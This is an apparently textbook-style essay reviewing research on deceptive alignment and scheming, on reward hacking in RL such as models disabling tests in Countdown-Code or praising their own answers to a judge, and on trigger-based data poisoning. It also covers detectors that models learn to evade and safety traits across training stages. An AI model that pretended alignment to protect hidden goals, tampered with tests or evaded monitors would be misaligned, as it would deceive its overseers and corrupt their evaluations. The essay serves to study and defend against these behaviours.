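*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) illustrates the problem with an image classifier trained to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. The network could learn to use either colour or shape, and both rules would always be right in training. Only a test with the colours swapped would show which rule it had learned. Hubinger says networks consistently learn the colour rule. A training method's *inductive bias* is its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A commenter replied that the data can also create such tendencies. For example, networks often learn textures because developers train them on small crops of images that rarely show a whole shape.

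Models that behave alike in training could also have different motives. In *deceptive alignment*, a model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training so that training won't change that goal before the model can act on it. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "scheming" to mean seeking high reward in training as a way to gain power later. A model that pursues reward for its own sake is not a schemer in this sense, though it may also pretend to be better aligned than it is.

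Hubinger asks how likely deceptive alignment is under high path dependence, where the route through training shapes the result, and under low path dependence, where similar runs end with much the same solution. In 2022 he thought low path dependence slightly more likely but took both seriously. He cited copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data as evidence for high path dependence. His evidence for low path dependence included networks that learn an arithmetic task haphazardly for a long time and then converge on the exact algorithm. This convergence disappears without a penalty on large weights, so that evidence itself depends on the training setup.

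### If the path matters

Hubinger assumes that training is varied and demanding enough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then achieve perfect scores:

| Kind of model | Why it behaves well | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Its own goals match what the developers want | Perfect its goals before it understands the training process |
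| Corrigibly aligned | Its goal is to find out what the developers want and do it | Connect its goals accurately to its knowledge of what they want |
| Deceptively aligned | It has another goal, which good behaviour now will help it achieve later | Extend an existing goal into the long term |

All three start with *proxies*, goals that usually go along with the intended one. For example, an agent trained to collect a gold coin at the right-hand edge of a game level learned to move right instead. Developers can expose this mistake by moving the coin, and Hubinger assumes that they do the equivalent for every proxy they can find.

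He thinks internal alignment is unlikely because a model gains more from learning how the world works than from small corrections to its proxy goals. So it will probably learn about its own training while its goals are still imperfect. By then it knows more about what the developers want than its goals reflect, and training can raise the reward by getting the model to act on that knowledge.

Corrigible alignment connects the model's goals to its knowledge, but many possible connections are only almost right. For example, the model might aim to do what a certain person says, or what the head of the company says. Hubinger compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother. Each slightly wrong connection loses some reward and needs another correction, so training takes many steps to reach corrigible alignment.

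The deceptive route needs only one kind of change, in which a model that pursues coins in the current game starts to pursue them at all future times. Because it understands training, it can work out that the best way to get coins later is to do whatever training rewards now. Everything it knows about what the developers want then immediately improves its score, which is why Hubinger considers this route the most likely.

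From then on, the reward no longer depends on which goal the model has. A model that secretly pursued stamps would behave in training just like one that pursued coins. The goal therefore has a selective advantage of zero in the growth law, and RL does not select against it. This would be an extreme form of lock-in, because even a new reward would change only the goal the model pretends to have. Carlsmith doubts that pretending would protect the real goal this well. Training continues to adjust the model, the model's goals may be entangled with its abilities, and a goal that has no effect on behaviour could drift. If so, the model would have less to gain from pretending.

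If the path matters, developers have a chance to intervene early. Hubinger suggests inspecting a model's proxies before it understands training, when it has no reason to hide them, and correcting them then. Once a model is deceptive, training against any deception developers catch may only teach it to be more careful. But with high path dependence, a second laboratory using nearly the same recipe could get a different model, so a safety test of one would be weak evidence about the other.

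### If only the general bias matters

Under low path dependence, Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. Simplicity here means how little information the weights need to specify the model. All three kinds need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ in their goals. An internally aligned model has to specify everything the developers want, and a corrigibly aligned one has to specify an accurate connection to those wishes. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, even a very simple one, and that goal doesn't need to become more complex as the developers' wishes do.

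In the usual idealisation, each extra bit needed to describe a solution halves its prior probability. If the deceptive model were ten bits simpler, training would favour it by about 1,000 to one. Nobody knows how large the real gap is, but Hubinger thinks developers might overcome ten bits with fairly simple measures, while 10,000 bits might force them to redesign training.

Training pressure for speed favours the aligned models, because a deceptive model has to work out each time that behaving well serves its goal. But Hubinger expects developers to avoid applying this pressure strongly because it harms performance. He cites a translation experiment in which networks only just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data. He therefore expects deceptive alignment by default in this case too.

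A commenter under the talk identified a weakness in the simplicity argument. A deceptive model needs a full representation of what the developers want in order to imitate it. An aligned model has the same representation, and its goals can refer to it instead of describing the developers' wishes a second time. The comparison is then between a short reference and a short description of a long-term goal, and it is no longer obvious which is simpler. Carlsmith likewise argues that both kinds of model need concepts such as honesty, and guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs any benefit of a simpler goal.

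### Understanding first, goals later

In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton agrees that the order of learning is crucial but expects a safer order. Deceptive alignment requires a model to pursue goals, care about what happens after the current training episode, understand what training is meant to achieve, and know that it is in training. The danger is greatest if the model forms its own goals before it understands the purpose of training. But a language model learns about following instructions and behaving ethically during pretraining, when it probably has no lasting goals. Fine-tuning can then give it goals based on these concepts.

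Wheaton argues that the concepts don't have to be accurate. Suppose a model's goal is to follow instructions within ethical limits, but it misunderstands some of the limits. It can't be pretending to share the developers' aim, because it believes its own version is that aim. Its mistakes reduce its reward, so training corrects its understanding and its goal together.

His other main argument is that training changes a model in small steps. A goal that extends slightly further into the future would compete with earning reward now, but it wouldn't make pretending worthwhile, since the model would still be in training at that point. The first step towards a long-term goal would therefore lower the reward, and training would push the model back.

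But a model can understand an aim without adopting it, as Hubinger's deceptive model does. The concept a model adopts as its goal depends on the reward. If human raters favour flattery, a model that aims to please them will get more reward than one that aims to be helpful. Wheaton assumes that training includes enough cases to distinguish the intended goal from alternatives, and he excludes models that pursue reward directly. His estimate of less than 1% therefore covers only one kind of misalignment. He also expects developers to start with short tasks, so that a model learns the right goals before they train it to plan far ahead.

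Commenters under Hubinger's talk also questioned the deceptive route. One doubted that extending a goal is always easy, since a goal such as wrapping up the current task makes sense only near the end of that task. The same commenter argued that a model would learn the developers' wishes in detail mainly because it was already using them to choose its actions. Its goals would then improve along with its knowledge of those wishes, so there would be no large gap between the two for deception to close.

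Another commenter pointed out that if every update follows the average over a fixed dataset, the order of the data makes no difference, so Hubinger's assumptions may not produce path dependence. This objection is weaker in RL, where the model's behaviour determines its next training data. Jang and colleagues (2026) ask whether models could influence their own RL by choosing what to explore.

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans and was trained with standard methods. Hubinger estimated a roughly 90% chance that deceptive alignment would eventually appear if developers keep scaling up RL in complex environments without limit. These estimates concern different situations, but they differ from Wheaton's mostly because of disagreement over the premises, which nobody had measured.

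### Which premises experiments can test

Experiments have supported the first premise, that models can do equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere, as MacDiarmid and colleagues' models did with and without permission to cheat. Researchers can test whether order matters by teaching a model the same things in a different sequence, and whether an early disposition lasts by later rewarding the opposite behaviour. They can also test whether models can detect when they are being trained or evaluated. A later comment under Hubinger's talk cites recent work on this as support for his argument.

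It is much harder to test whether a small change to the weights can turn a short-term goal into a long-term one. Behaviour in training can't settle this because, according to the theory, the aligned and deceptive models will behave identically there. Researchers would need to examine the model's internals or build models with known hidden goals. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger recommends both. He notes that the misaligned models found so far were easy to detect, partly because they wrote out their misaligned reasoning. These models therefore provide little evidence about a model that hides its goal well.

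### Choosing among characters

A model may draw its goals from characters it learned in pretraining rather than build them from scratch. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. For a training example with prompt x and response y, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and predict that training will make the assistant more like that character.

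In the strictest version of this idea, fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule. Suppose a model starts with a 2% probability that the assistant is malicious and a 98% probability that it is honest. A malicious assistant leaves a security hole in half of its programs, and an honest one does so by accident in 1%. One insecure program raises the probability of malice to 51%, and a second raises it to 98%. If the prompt asks for insecure code, either kind of assistant would write it, so the probability stays at 2%. This is another explanation of why inoculation prompting works. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version too strong, and each example in real fine-tuning usually shifts the probabilities less, but the calculation shows how a few demonstrations could change behaviour in areas far from their subject.

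On this view, the effect of a small demonstration set depends more on what it implies about the assistant's character than on its size. A thousand correct sums would imply very little, because almost any competent character could write them. Demonstrations that achieve the same result can also imply different things. An assistant asked to reveal confidential instructions can claim not to know them or say that it can't share them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the assistant more willing to lie in general. Small sets should work less well for traits that few characters have, such as being comfortable with being switched off. For these traits, Marks and colleagues recommend adding suitable stories or descriptions to the training text before post-training.

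Some evidence for the persona view comes from models' internals. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues (2025), which identified a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Jose and Stastny's experiment fits this view less well, because learning to cheat still made their model more misaligned even though it had accepted documents that described reward hacking as useful.

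The strict version also predicts that a fixed set of demonstrations should have the same effect in any order, because the order of evidence doesn't matter under Bayes' rule. The result would still depend heavily on how probable each character was under the model at the start. In RL, however, the model generates its next training examples in its current character. If two characters earn equal reward, chance in the first few rounds could lead identical models to different characters.

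The persona view may become less accurate as developers use more RL. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned chess and Go through RL from scratch, without human characters. They hadn't found the view less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they expect much more post-training to make goals that don't belong to any character more likely. Hubinger also thinks small amounts of RL mostly bring out an existing persona, while enough RL on long tasks, such as running a business, would create agents with long-term goals. Such tasks would weaken Wheaton's argument about small steps, because they directly reward planning ahead. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem at 10–15% for RL that selects a misaligned persona and 20–25% for RL on long tasks.

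Hubinger recommends teaching a model about the character its developers want before RL begins, so that RL is more likely to produce that character. He cites an experiment in which he and his colleagues gave a model documents about an AI that panders to the system scoring its answers. They then trained the model to show some of the traits in the documents, and it acquired the others. Hubinger hopes developers can use the same method to teach good traits that are hard to check, by rewarding related traits that are easier to check.

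## Can a few bad demonstrations lead RL to cheating?

If a model takes on the kind of character that would have written its training examples, a few dishonest examples could do a lot of harm. Developers may include some by accident, because they often collect SFT data from a stronger model, and strong models sometimes cheat. Khalifa and colleagues measured how RL affects a model fine-tuned on such data, using the number game, in which the model can either solve the problem or tamper with the test.

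### Two rewards for every answer

In most programming tasks, cheating is hard to count because nobody has an exact check of what the program should do. Countdown-Code provides one. The measured reward is 1 if the test passes in the files the model returns. The true reward is 1 if the model's expression reaches the original target and uses each original number once. A response that earns the measured reward but not the true reward counts as cheating. RL uses the measured reward and a basic formatting reward, and the true reward is kept for evaluation.

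Eight open models with three to eight billion parameters first went through RL without any demonstrations. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although they could have cheated at any time.

### How cheats pass the filter

The demonstrations came from OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which wrote about 16,000 solutions. Nobody asked it to cheat, but it occasionally did when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers then kept only the solutions that passed the test, as is common practice. Of the remaining 15,599, about 187 (1.2%) were cheats.

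This filter discards honest failures but keeps successful cheats, because they defeat the test it relies on. Suppose a teacher model attempts 100 hard problems, solves 20, fails honestly on 70 and cheats on 10. Cheats are 10% of its responses but a third of those that pass. If the teacher can't solve a problem, every passing response to it is a cheat. In Countdown-Code the filter removed only a few hundred solutions, so it barely changed the share of cheats, but it could raise that share a lot on harder tasks.

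Developers run the same risk when they choose RL problems by how often a model passes them. *Occamy-1.0* (Accio Team, 2026), a report on a model for office work, describes a task that required a nonexistent tool. Some attempts could still pass by bypassing the intended interface, so the task looked solvable, and RL on it would have reinforced the workaround. The team now restricts access and audits attempts during both data selection and training. Its latest audit of 4,352 attempts confirmed four cheats, all on the same task. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model that works through a command line, warns that cheating can contaminate SFT data. Its developers exclude any attempt that an audit confirms as a cheat.

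### From 1% to 96%

Khalifa and colleagues trained the six honest models on the filtered solutions for five passes and then repeated the RL. All six almost never cheated at the start of RL, but most began to cheat within about 100 updates. The cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems in the final test. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. The researchers suggest that differences in earlier training kept Llama-3.1-8B from learning to cheat, but they didn't test this.

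SFT by itself didn't cause the cheating. When the researchers removed the cheats from the demonstrations for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and left the rest of the training unchanged, cheating stayed near zero throughout RL. The true reward rose to about 0.78, higher than in any other version of the experiment.

The growth law helps explain why so few cheats were enough. Each update used 256 rollouts, eight for each of 32 problems. A model that cheated as often as its demonstrations would do so in about three of them, so RL would have cheats to reinforce from the start. The teacher cheated when it was stuck, and a model that imitates it will probably do the same. If one rollout in a group cheats and the other seven fail honestly, the cheat gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Cheating therefore has its largest selective advantage on the problems the model most needs to practise.

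As cheating spread, honest performance stopped improving in some models and fell in others. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B stopped using correct methods they had already learned.

### The share of bad examples and their number

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether some models were more resistant only because they had seen too few cheats. They built sets of exactly 2,000 demonstrations and replaced some honest solutions with cheats. The table shows roughly how often three models cheated after RL.

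| Cheats among 2,000 demonstrations | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (5%) | 80% | 19% | 40% |
| 200 (10%) or 400 (20%) | 80% | 45–52% | 45–52% |

In all three models, cheating took longest to spread with 5%, as the growth law predicts. Under the plain gradient, a behaviour needs about 25 units of time to grow from 5% to 50%, compared with 13 from 10% and 7 from 20%. The law doesn't predict that the two Qwen models would level off at different rates. One possible reason is that a slower start gives the model time to improve at arithmetic, which leaves it less to gain from cheating.

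The researchers conclude that the share of cheats drives the effect. But every set had 2,000 examples, so the number of cheats rose along with the share, and this experiment can't separate the two. A comparison between experiments shows that the number can't be all that matters. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after seeing about 187 cheats among 15,599 demonstrations, but about 80% of the time after seeing 100 among 2,000. The larger set also contained eight times as many honest solutions, which may have reduced cheating by making the model better at the task.

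*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrary result on Countdown-Code, using 15,000 training examples with cheats in 10% of the demonstrations. After RL, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated more than 96% of the time, about twice as often as the same model did in the other study, which had the same share of cheats but only 2,000 examples. The two studies used different RL settings, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer can't define a safe level of contamination by the share of cheats alone.

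Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of bad examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents in which nonsense followed a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents were not enough, but with 250, every model learned to produce nonsense after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

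Khalifa and colleagues attribute the contrast to their models being smaller, and so perhaps needing a higher concentration of bad examples. This is hard to accept because their three models have about three billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues found the same result in models from 600 million parameters upwards.

The trigger is a more likely explanation. In the poisoned data, nonsense always follows the trigger, and no amount of clean text teaches the model another response to it. In Countdown-Code, honest and dishonest solutions answer the same kind of prompt, so each honest example makes cheating less likely. A model that imitates such data should cheat at a rate roughly equal to the share of demonstrations that cheat.

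The experiments also differ in the training that followed the bad examples. Souly and colleagues used no RL, and when they continued pretraining on clean text after a similar attack, the planted behaviour slowly weakened. In Countdown-Code, RL rewarded the planted behaviour and strengthened it.

### What the models learned from the cheats

The demonstrations seem to have influenced how a model cheated as well as how often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the teacher's cheats, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through RL alone, left the test intact and changed the problem to one it could solve. It did this on about 60% of problems. The two models differ in size as well as in training, so the comparison doesn't prove that the demonstrations determined the method.

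The models also cheated more on ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the models on two standard problem sets, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset, and showed the models up to three of the tests for each problem. Another language model judged whether programs that passed these visible tests had exploited them, for example by storing the expected answers. Its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

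| Model | HumanEval before training | HumanEval after SFT and RL | LeetCodeDataset after SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | not given | 17% | 10% |

Qwen3-8B cheated in only 3% of its passing HumanEval solutions after SFT, so most of the increase in its cheating came from RL. The models had learned to cheat by disabling a test, but on the new problems they wrote programs that fitted the visible examples. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit tests. However, the new problems used almost the same instructions and file format as the training problems, so the results provide little evidence about behaviour outside programming.

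RL can also amplify bad habits from a teacher when the reward comes from a judge. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained models to answer science questions, and a language model judge scored the answers against a list of criteria. The SFT demonstrations came from a teacher that had seen the criteria and been told to score as highly as possible. After 600 RL updates, 75.2% of the model's answers contained phrases that referred to the criteria or praised the answer itself. One answer received full marks for stating that it provided a complete derivation. When the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

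A second model learned from the same teacher, but it wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. After the same RL, only 1.7% of its answers contained the suspicious phrases, and stricter marking lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first model had copied empty claims from the teacher's answers. They didn't count these claims in the demonstrations or repeat the training with the claims removed, so the evidence is weaker than in Countdown-Code.

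### Removing the cheats or making them pay less

Cleaning the demonstrations was the most effective remedy in Countdown-Code. This requires an exact check of every solution, but only once, before training. Developers who lack such a check can penalise cheating during RL. Khalifa and colleagues gave honest solutions a reward of 1, failures 0 and cheats 1 − p, where the penalty p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties kept cheating below 20%, and larger penalties worked faster. Honest performance recovered and kept improving, whereas instructions not to tamper with the test reduced it.

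Cheating still earned more than failing honestly under every penalty. If cheating always works, an honest attempt has the higher average reward only when its chance of success is above 1 − p for a penalty of p. This threshold is 75% for the smallest penalty and 25% for the largest, which may explain why larger penalties worked faster. The penalties also reduced cheating on other problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

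In Countdown-Code, a simple comparison of files reveals any tampering. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, tested what happens when the detector makes mistakes. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which the model's program could replace the function that tested it. There were no bad demonstrations, and before RL the model cheated or tried to in only 0.09% of its responses, or about one response every four updates with batches of 256 rollouts. Even so, the model learned to cheat in every unprotected run, usually within 80 to 100 updates, and ended up cheating about 79% of the time. Clean demonstrations therefore don't guarantee safety if the reward has a loophole.

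The researchers compared two ways of using a detector. A penalty subtracted the reward for a correct answer from the reward of every flagged rollout, while screening left flagged rollouts out of the update. The detectors included exact labels, a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and another language model acting as a judge. They ran each combination three times.

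| Detector | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe | 0% cheating | One run in three learned to cheat |
| Judge | Some protection | Two runs in three learned to cheat |

Screening was less reliable because it removes cheats without discouraging them. Even with exact labels, some correct programs also tried to replace the test, and these stayed in the training data and became more common. But penalties hurt the model's programming ability slightly more, and at equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. The judge was right only about half the time during training, and using it for either screening or penalties clearly reduced what the model learned.

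A penalty can also be too small for its detector. A correct answer earned 3 points and the right format another 0.5. With labels that were right 90% of the time and a penalty of 3, a cheat earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. One run in three learned to cheat under these conditions. Any penalty above about 3.3 would have made cheating worth less than failing, but it would also have punished honest programs more harshly whenever the detector was wrong.

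The benchmark also tested inoculation prompts, which gave modest protection that varied widely between runs. The most protective prompt reduced programming performance the most. Each run with a probe cost about $60. Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, a funding page for the project, lists a total of $7,909, including $884 for the judge.

### When the remedies met a harder test

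*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, used ten seeds and twice as many updates. This time, in most runs with a simple probe or judge penalty, the model learned to cheat in ways the detector missed. A detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Simulated detectors that made random mistakes did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes.

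The detectors also differed between the two studies. In 2025, the probe was trained on examples of this type of cheating, and the judge's instructions described it. In the later study, the standard probe was trained on other datasets, and the judge received only a general description. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of cheating from three unprotected runs, it suppressed cheating again. A developer may therefore need to let a few runs develop cheating to build a good detector. The researchers found no remedy that fully prevented cheating without reducing performance.

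*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar approach in a developer's own training. A grader sets the reward of confirmed cheats to zero before the algorithm computes advantages. Confirmed cheats stayed below 2% of attempts throughout RL, but the developers had also fixed many loopholes beforehand, so this figure doesn't show how much the zero reward contributed. It also leaves out any cheats the grader missed.

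An ordinary KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. Damani and colleagues tried coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and cheating stayed above 96% with all of them, because the penalty for cheating is small. If the starting model cheats 10% of the time, a policy that always cheats but otherwise keeps the starting probabilities has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. At a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty subtracts only 0.023 from the reward, far less than the model gains by passing a test it would otherwise fail. Bad demonstrations weaken the penalty further, because they make cheating part of the starting behaviour that the penalty preserves.

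*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* tries to stop RL from changing how the model represents the task. It applies a KL penalty to the model's predictions of the prompt but not to its responses. On three tasks, this kept cheating below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training.

Damani and colleagues reduced cheating to 1% by training a second model, a *discriminator*, to tell the demonstrations from the policy's responses. They multiplied the measured reward by the discriminator's probability that a response was a demonstration. Cheating rose briefly at around update 30 and then fell. Suppose 10% of the demonstrations are cheats but half of the policy's passing responses are. An ideal discriminator would give a cheat a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, and an honest solution 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, so the cheat would earn less reward. In theory, this penalty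 disappears once cheats are as common in the policy's responses as in the demonstrations, so the method should work poorly if most demonstrations are bad.

Developers can also make honest work more rewarding. Wong and colleagues replaced some of their hard problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without a detector, the share of runs that learned to cheat fell from 100% to 60%, and cheating began about 70 updates later on average. The researchers suggest easier problems give RL more correct answers to reinforce, which works against cheating.

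## How much of a model's character is set before RL begins?

Cheating spreads during RL because it earns reward. Many other traits that matter for safety, such as refusing to help with a crime, don't affect whether a program passes its tests. If RL on coding tasks doesn't change these traits, the finished model should behave much as it did after SFT in these respects. A developer can check this by comparing the finished model with a copy that hasn't been through RL.

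### Gemini without its later training

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports such a test. The company's interpretability researchers fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's own SFT data, then compared them with the production versions.

| Test | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| ODCV, a published benchmark for agents | How often the agent breaks a constraint to reach its target |
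| Alignment dilemmas in a single prompt | How often the model makes the wrong choice, and how often it recognises the test |
| Harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful | Unsafe answers to the first and refusals of the second |
| Speeding up a program, timed by a script the model can't edit | How often the model cheats |
| 50,000 prompts from users of the free tier of AI Studio | How often an automatic grader finds various unwanted behaviours |

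The SFT-only and production versions had "remarkably similar" results across these tests, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and that SFT is a good place to intervene. They cautioned that the result may not hold for other model families or for future versions of Gemini.

They also warn that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts are probably false alarms, which can make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of answers. If one version really misbehaves in 0.1% of answers and the other in 0.3%, the grader will flag about 2.1% of the first version's answers and 2.3% of the second's, even though the second misbehaves three times as often.

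One commenter suggested that Google's safety RL may be ineffective, in which case the result would reflect Google's recipe rather than a limit of RL. Another asked how much of the effect comes from pretraining and how much from SFT, which can't be determined by comparing two fine-tuned versions. A third asked whether the SFT data included answers from a model given a special system prompt. The origin of the answers matters because, if the model that wrote them had been through RL, the SFT-only Gemini could have inherited some effects of RL by imitation.

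### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, so outsiders can see when a trait appears. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) tested the seven-billion-parameter checkpoints on two sets of harmful requests and measured how often the final answer provided real help.

| Version and test | Base model | After SFT | Finished model |
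|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Instruct, AILuminate | 35.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Think, AILuminate | 35.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the base model in every row. But the later stages doubled Instruct's unsafe answers on AILuminate. Preference tuning raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and RL then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The stages after SFT therefore matter to a developer who cares about the difference between 5% and 10%.

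Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found the same pattern in Instruct's expressed values. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during preference tuning. They could predict the changes during preference tuning from the training pairs alone by comparing the model's internal activations on the better and worse responses, with a rank correlation of 0.74. But most of the apparent change in values came from the model refusing less often.

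Some traits change much more between stages. Olmo 3's reasoning models sometimes remark, while considering a harmful request, that it may be a test. They rarely did so after pretraining. The remarks became common in SFT, fell sharply in preference tuning and rose again in RL, by about half on average across five safety benchmarks. The rise in SFT is explained by the training data, since the model that wrote the SFT responses made such remarks in 21% of its answers to one large set of safety prompts. In preference tuning, 8% of the preferred responses to the same prompts contained them. The rise in RL remains unexplained because the developers did not release the rollouts. Models also tend to refuse more often when they suspect a test, so a change in how often they make these remarks can look like a change in safety.

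### Stances on contested topics

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked a different kind of trait through training, the position a model takes on topics such as immigration and abortion. They wrote 550 questions based on prompts from people in 75 countries and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic.

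Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers. WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of this change happened within the first 9% of training. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged but raised the supportive share by 15 points. The researchers think WildChat made the models more neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides.

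The researchers then did preference tuning on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of paired better and worse responses. They compared PPO with DPO and SimPO, two methods that learn directly from the pairs without sampling new answers. The table shows the change in the share of supportive answers, in percentage points.

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +5 | +11 | +20 |
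| DPO | +7 | +2 | +1 |
| SimPO | +11 | +18 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. Most of them are, compared with WildChat's 38 points, but several are larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration. DPO also made answers about immigration and climate change less neutral by increasing opposition, a shift that its small figures don't capture.

The researchers attribute the weak effect to the preference data. The better and worse responses in UltraFeedback usually take similar positions, so training on them does little to change the model's own. When the researchers built pairs whose responses expressed different values, preference tuning changed the model's stances, by an amount that depended on the algorithm. A stance's stability under ordinary preference data is therefore not evidence that later training cannot change it.

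### How much comes from before SFT

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, compared the influence of the starting model with that of later training. They used a mathematical model of polite speech from psychology. Suppose a friend asks about a cake that deserves one star out of five. "Terrible" is informative, "amazing" is kind, and "not amazing" is a compromise. The theory scores each possible remark as

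utility = a × information + b × kindness + c × impression made

where the last term measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The probability of choosing a remark rises exponentially with its utility. Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights a, b and c from a model's choices, which shows how it trades one value against another.

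Murthy and colleagues trained every combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two sets of preference data and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference tuning. At the end, the starting model seemed to matter more than either the data or the algorithm. They attribute this to the base model and its pretraining data, but both starting models had already been through their developers' instruction tuning, which could explain the differences instead.

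*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) defines a base model's *alignment prior* as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour it draws on when playing a particular character, such as an AI assistant. Text about AI in the pretraining data shaped this prior, so a model's character is partly set before SFT begins. Post-training weakened the effect of this text but did not remove it.

### When RL does change a model's character

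Reflection AI found that RL can dramatically change how common Beam's behaviours are, which seems to contradict the Gemini result. Both can be true if the rewards in use don't favour most safety traits, so those traits stay at their SFT level. But Beam's rewards deliberately favoured certain traits. For example, one RL environment rewarded responses only if they satisfied every instruction, and Reflection AI reports that Beam's score on a separate test of instruction following rose by 24.7% over the course of RL.

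Refusals are likely to persist when the RL problems are all mathematics or code. The training prompts then include no harmful requests, so no rollout contains a refusal for the reward to strengthen or weaken. RL can change refusals only indirectly, through the weights they share with other behaviour.

The Olmo 3 variants trained with RL directly from the base model show how much the reward can matter. Latif and colleagues found that the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests.

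| RL training data | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% |
| Mixture | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General | 55.7% |

Mathematics training changed the rate least, as we would expect if its reward doesn't depend on refusals. General training may have raised it because judges of ordinary conversation tend to prefer an answer to a refusal. The variants differ in both prompts and rewards, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. It does show that RL isn't generally too weak to change safety behaviour.

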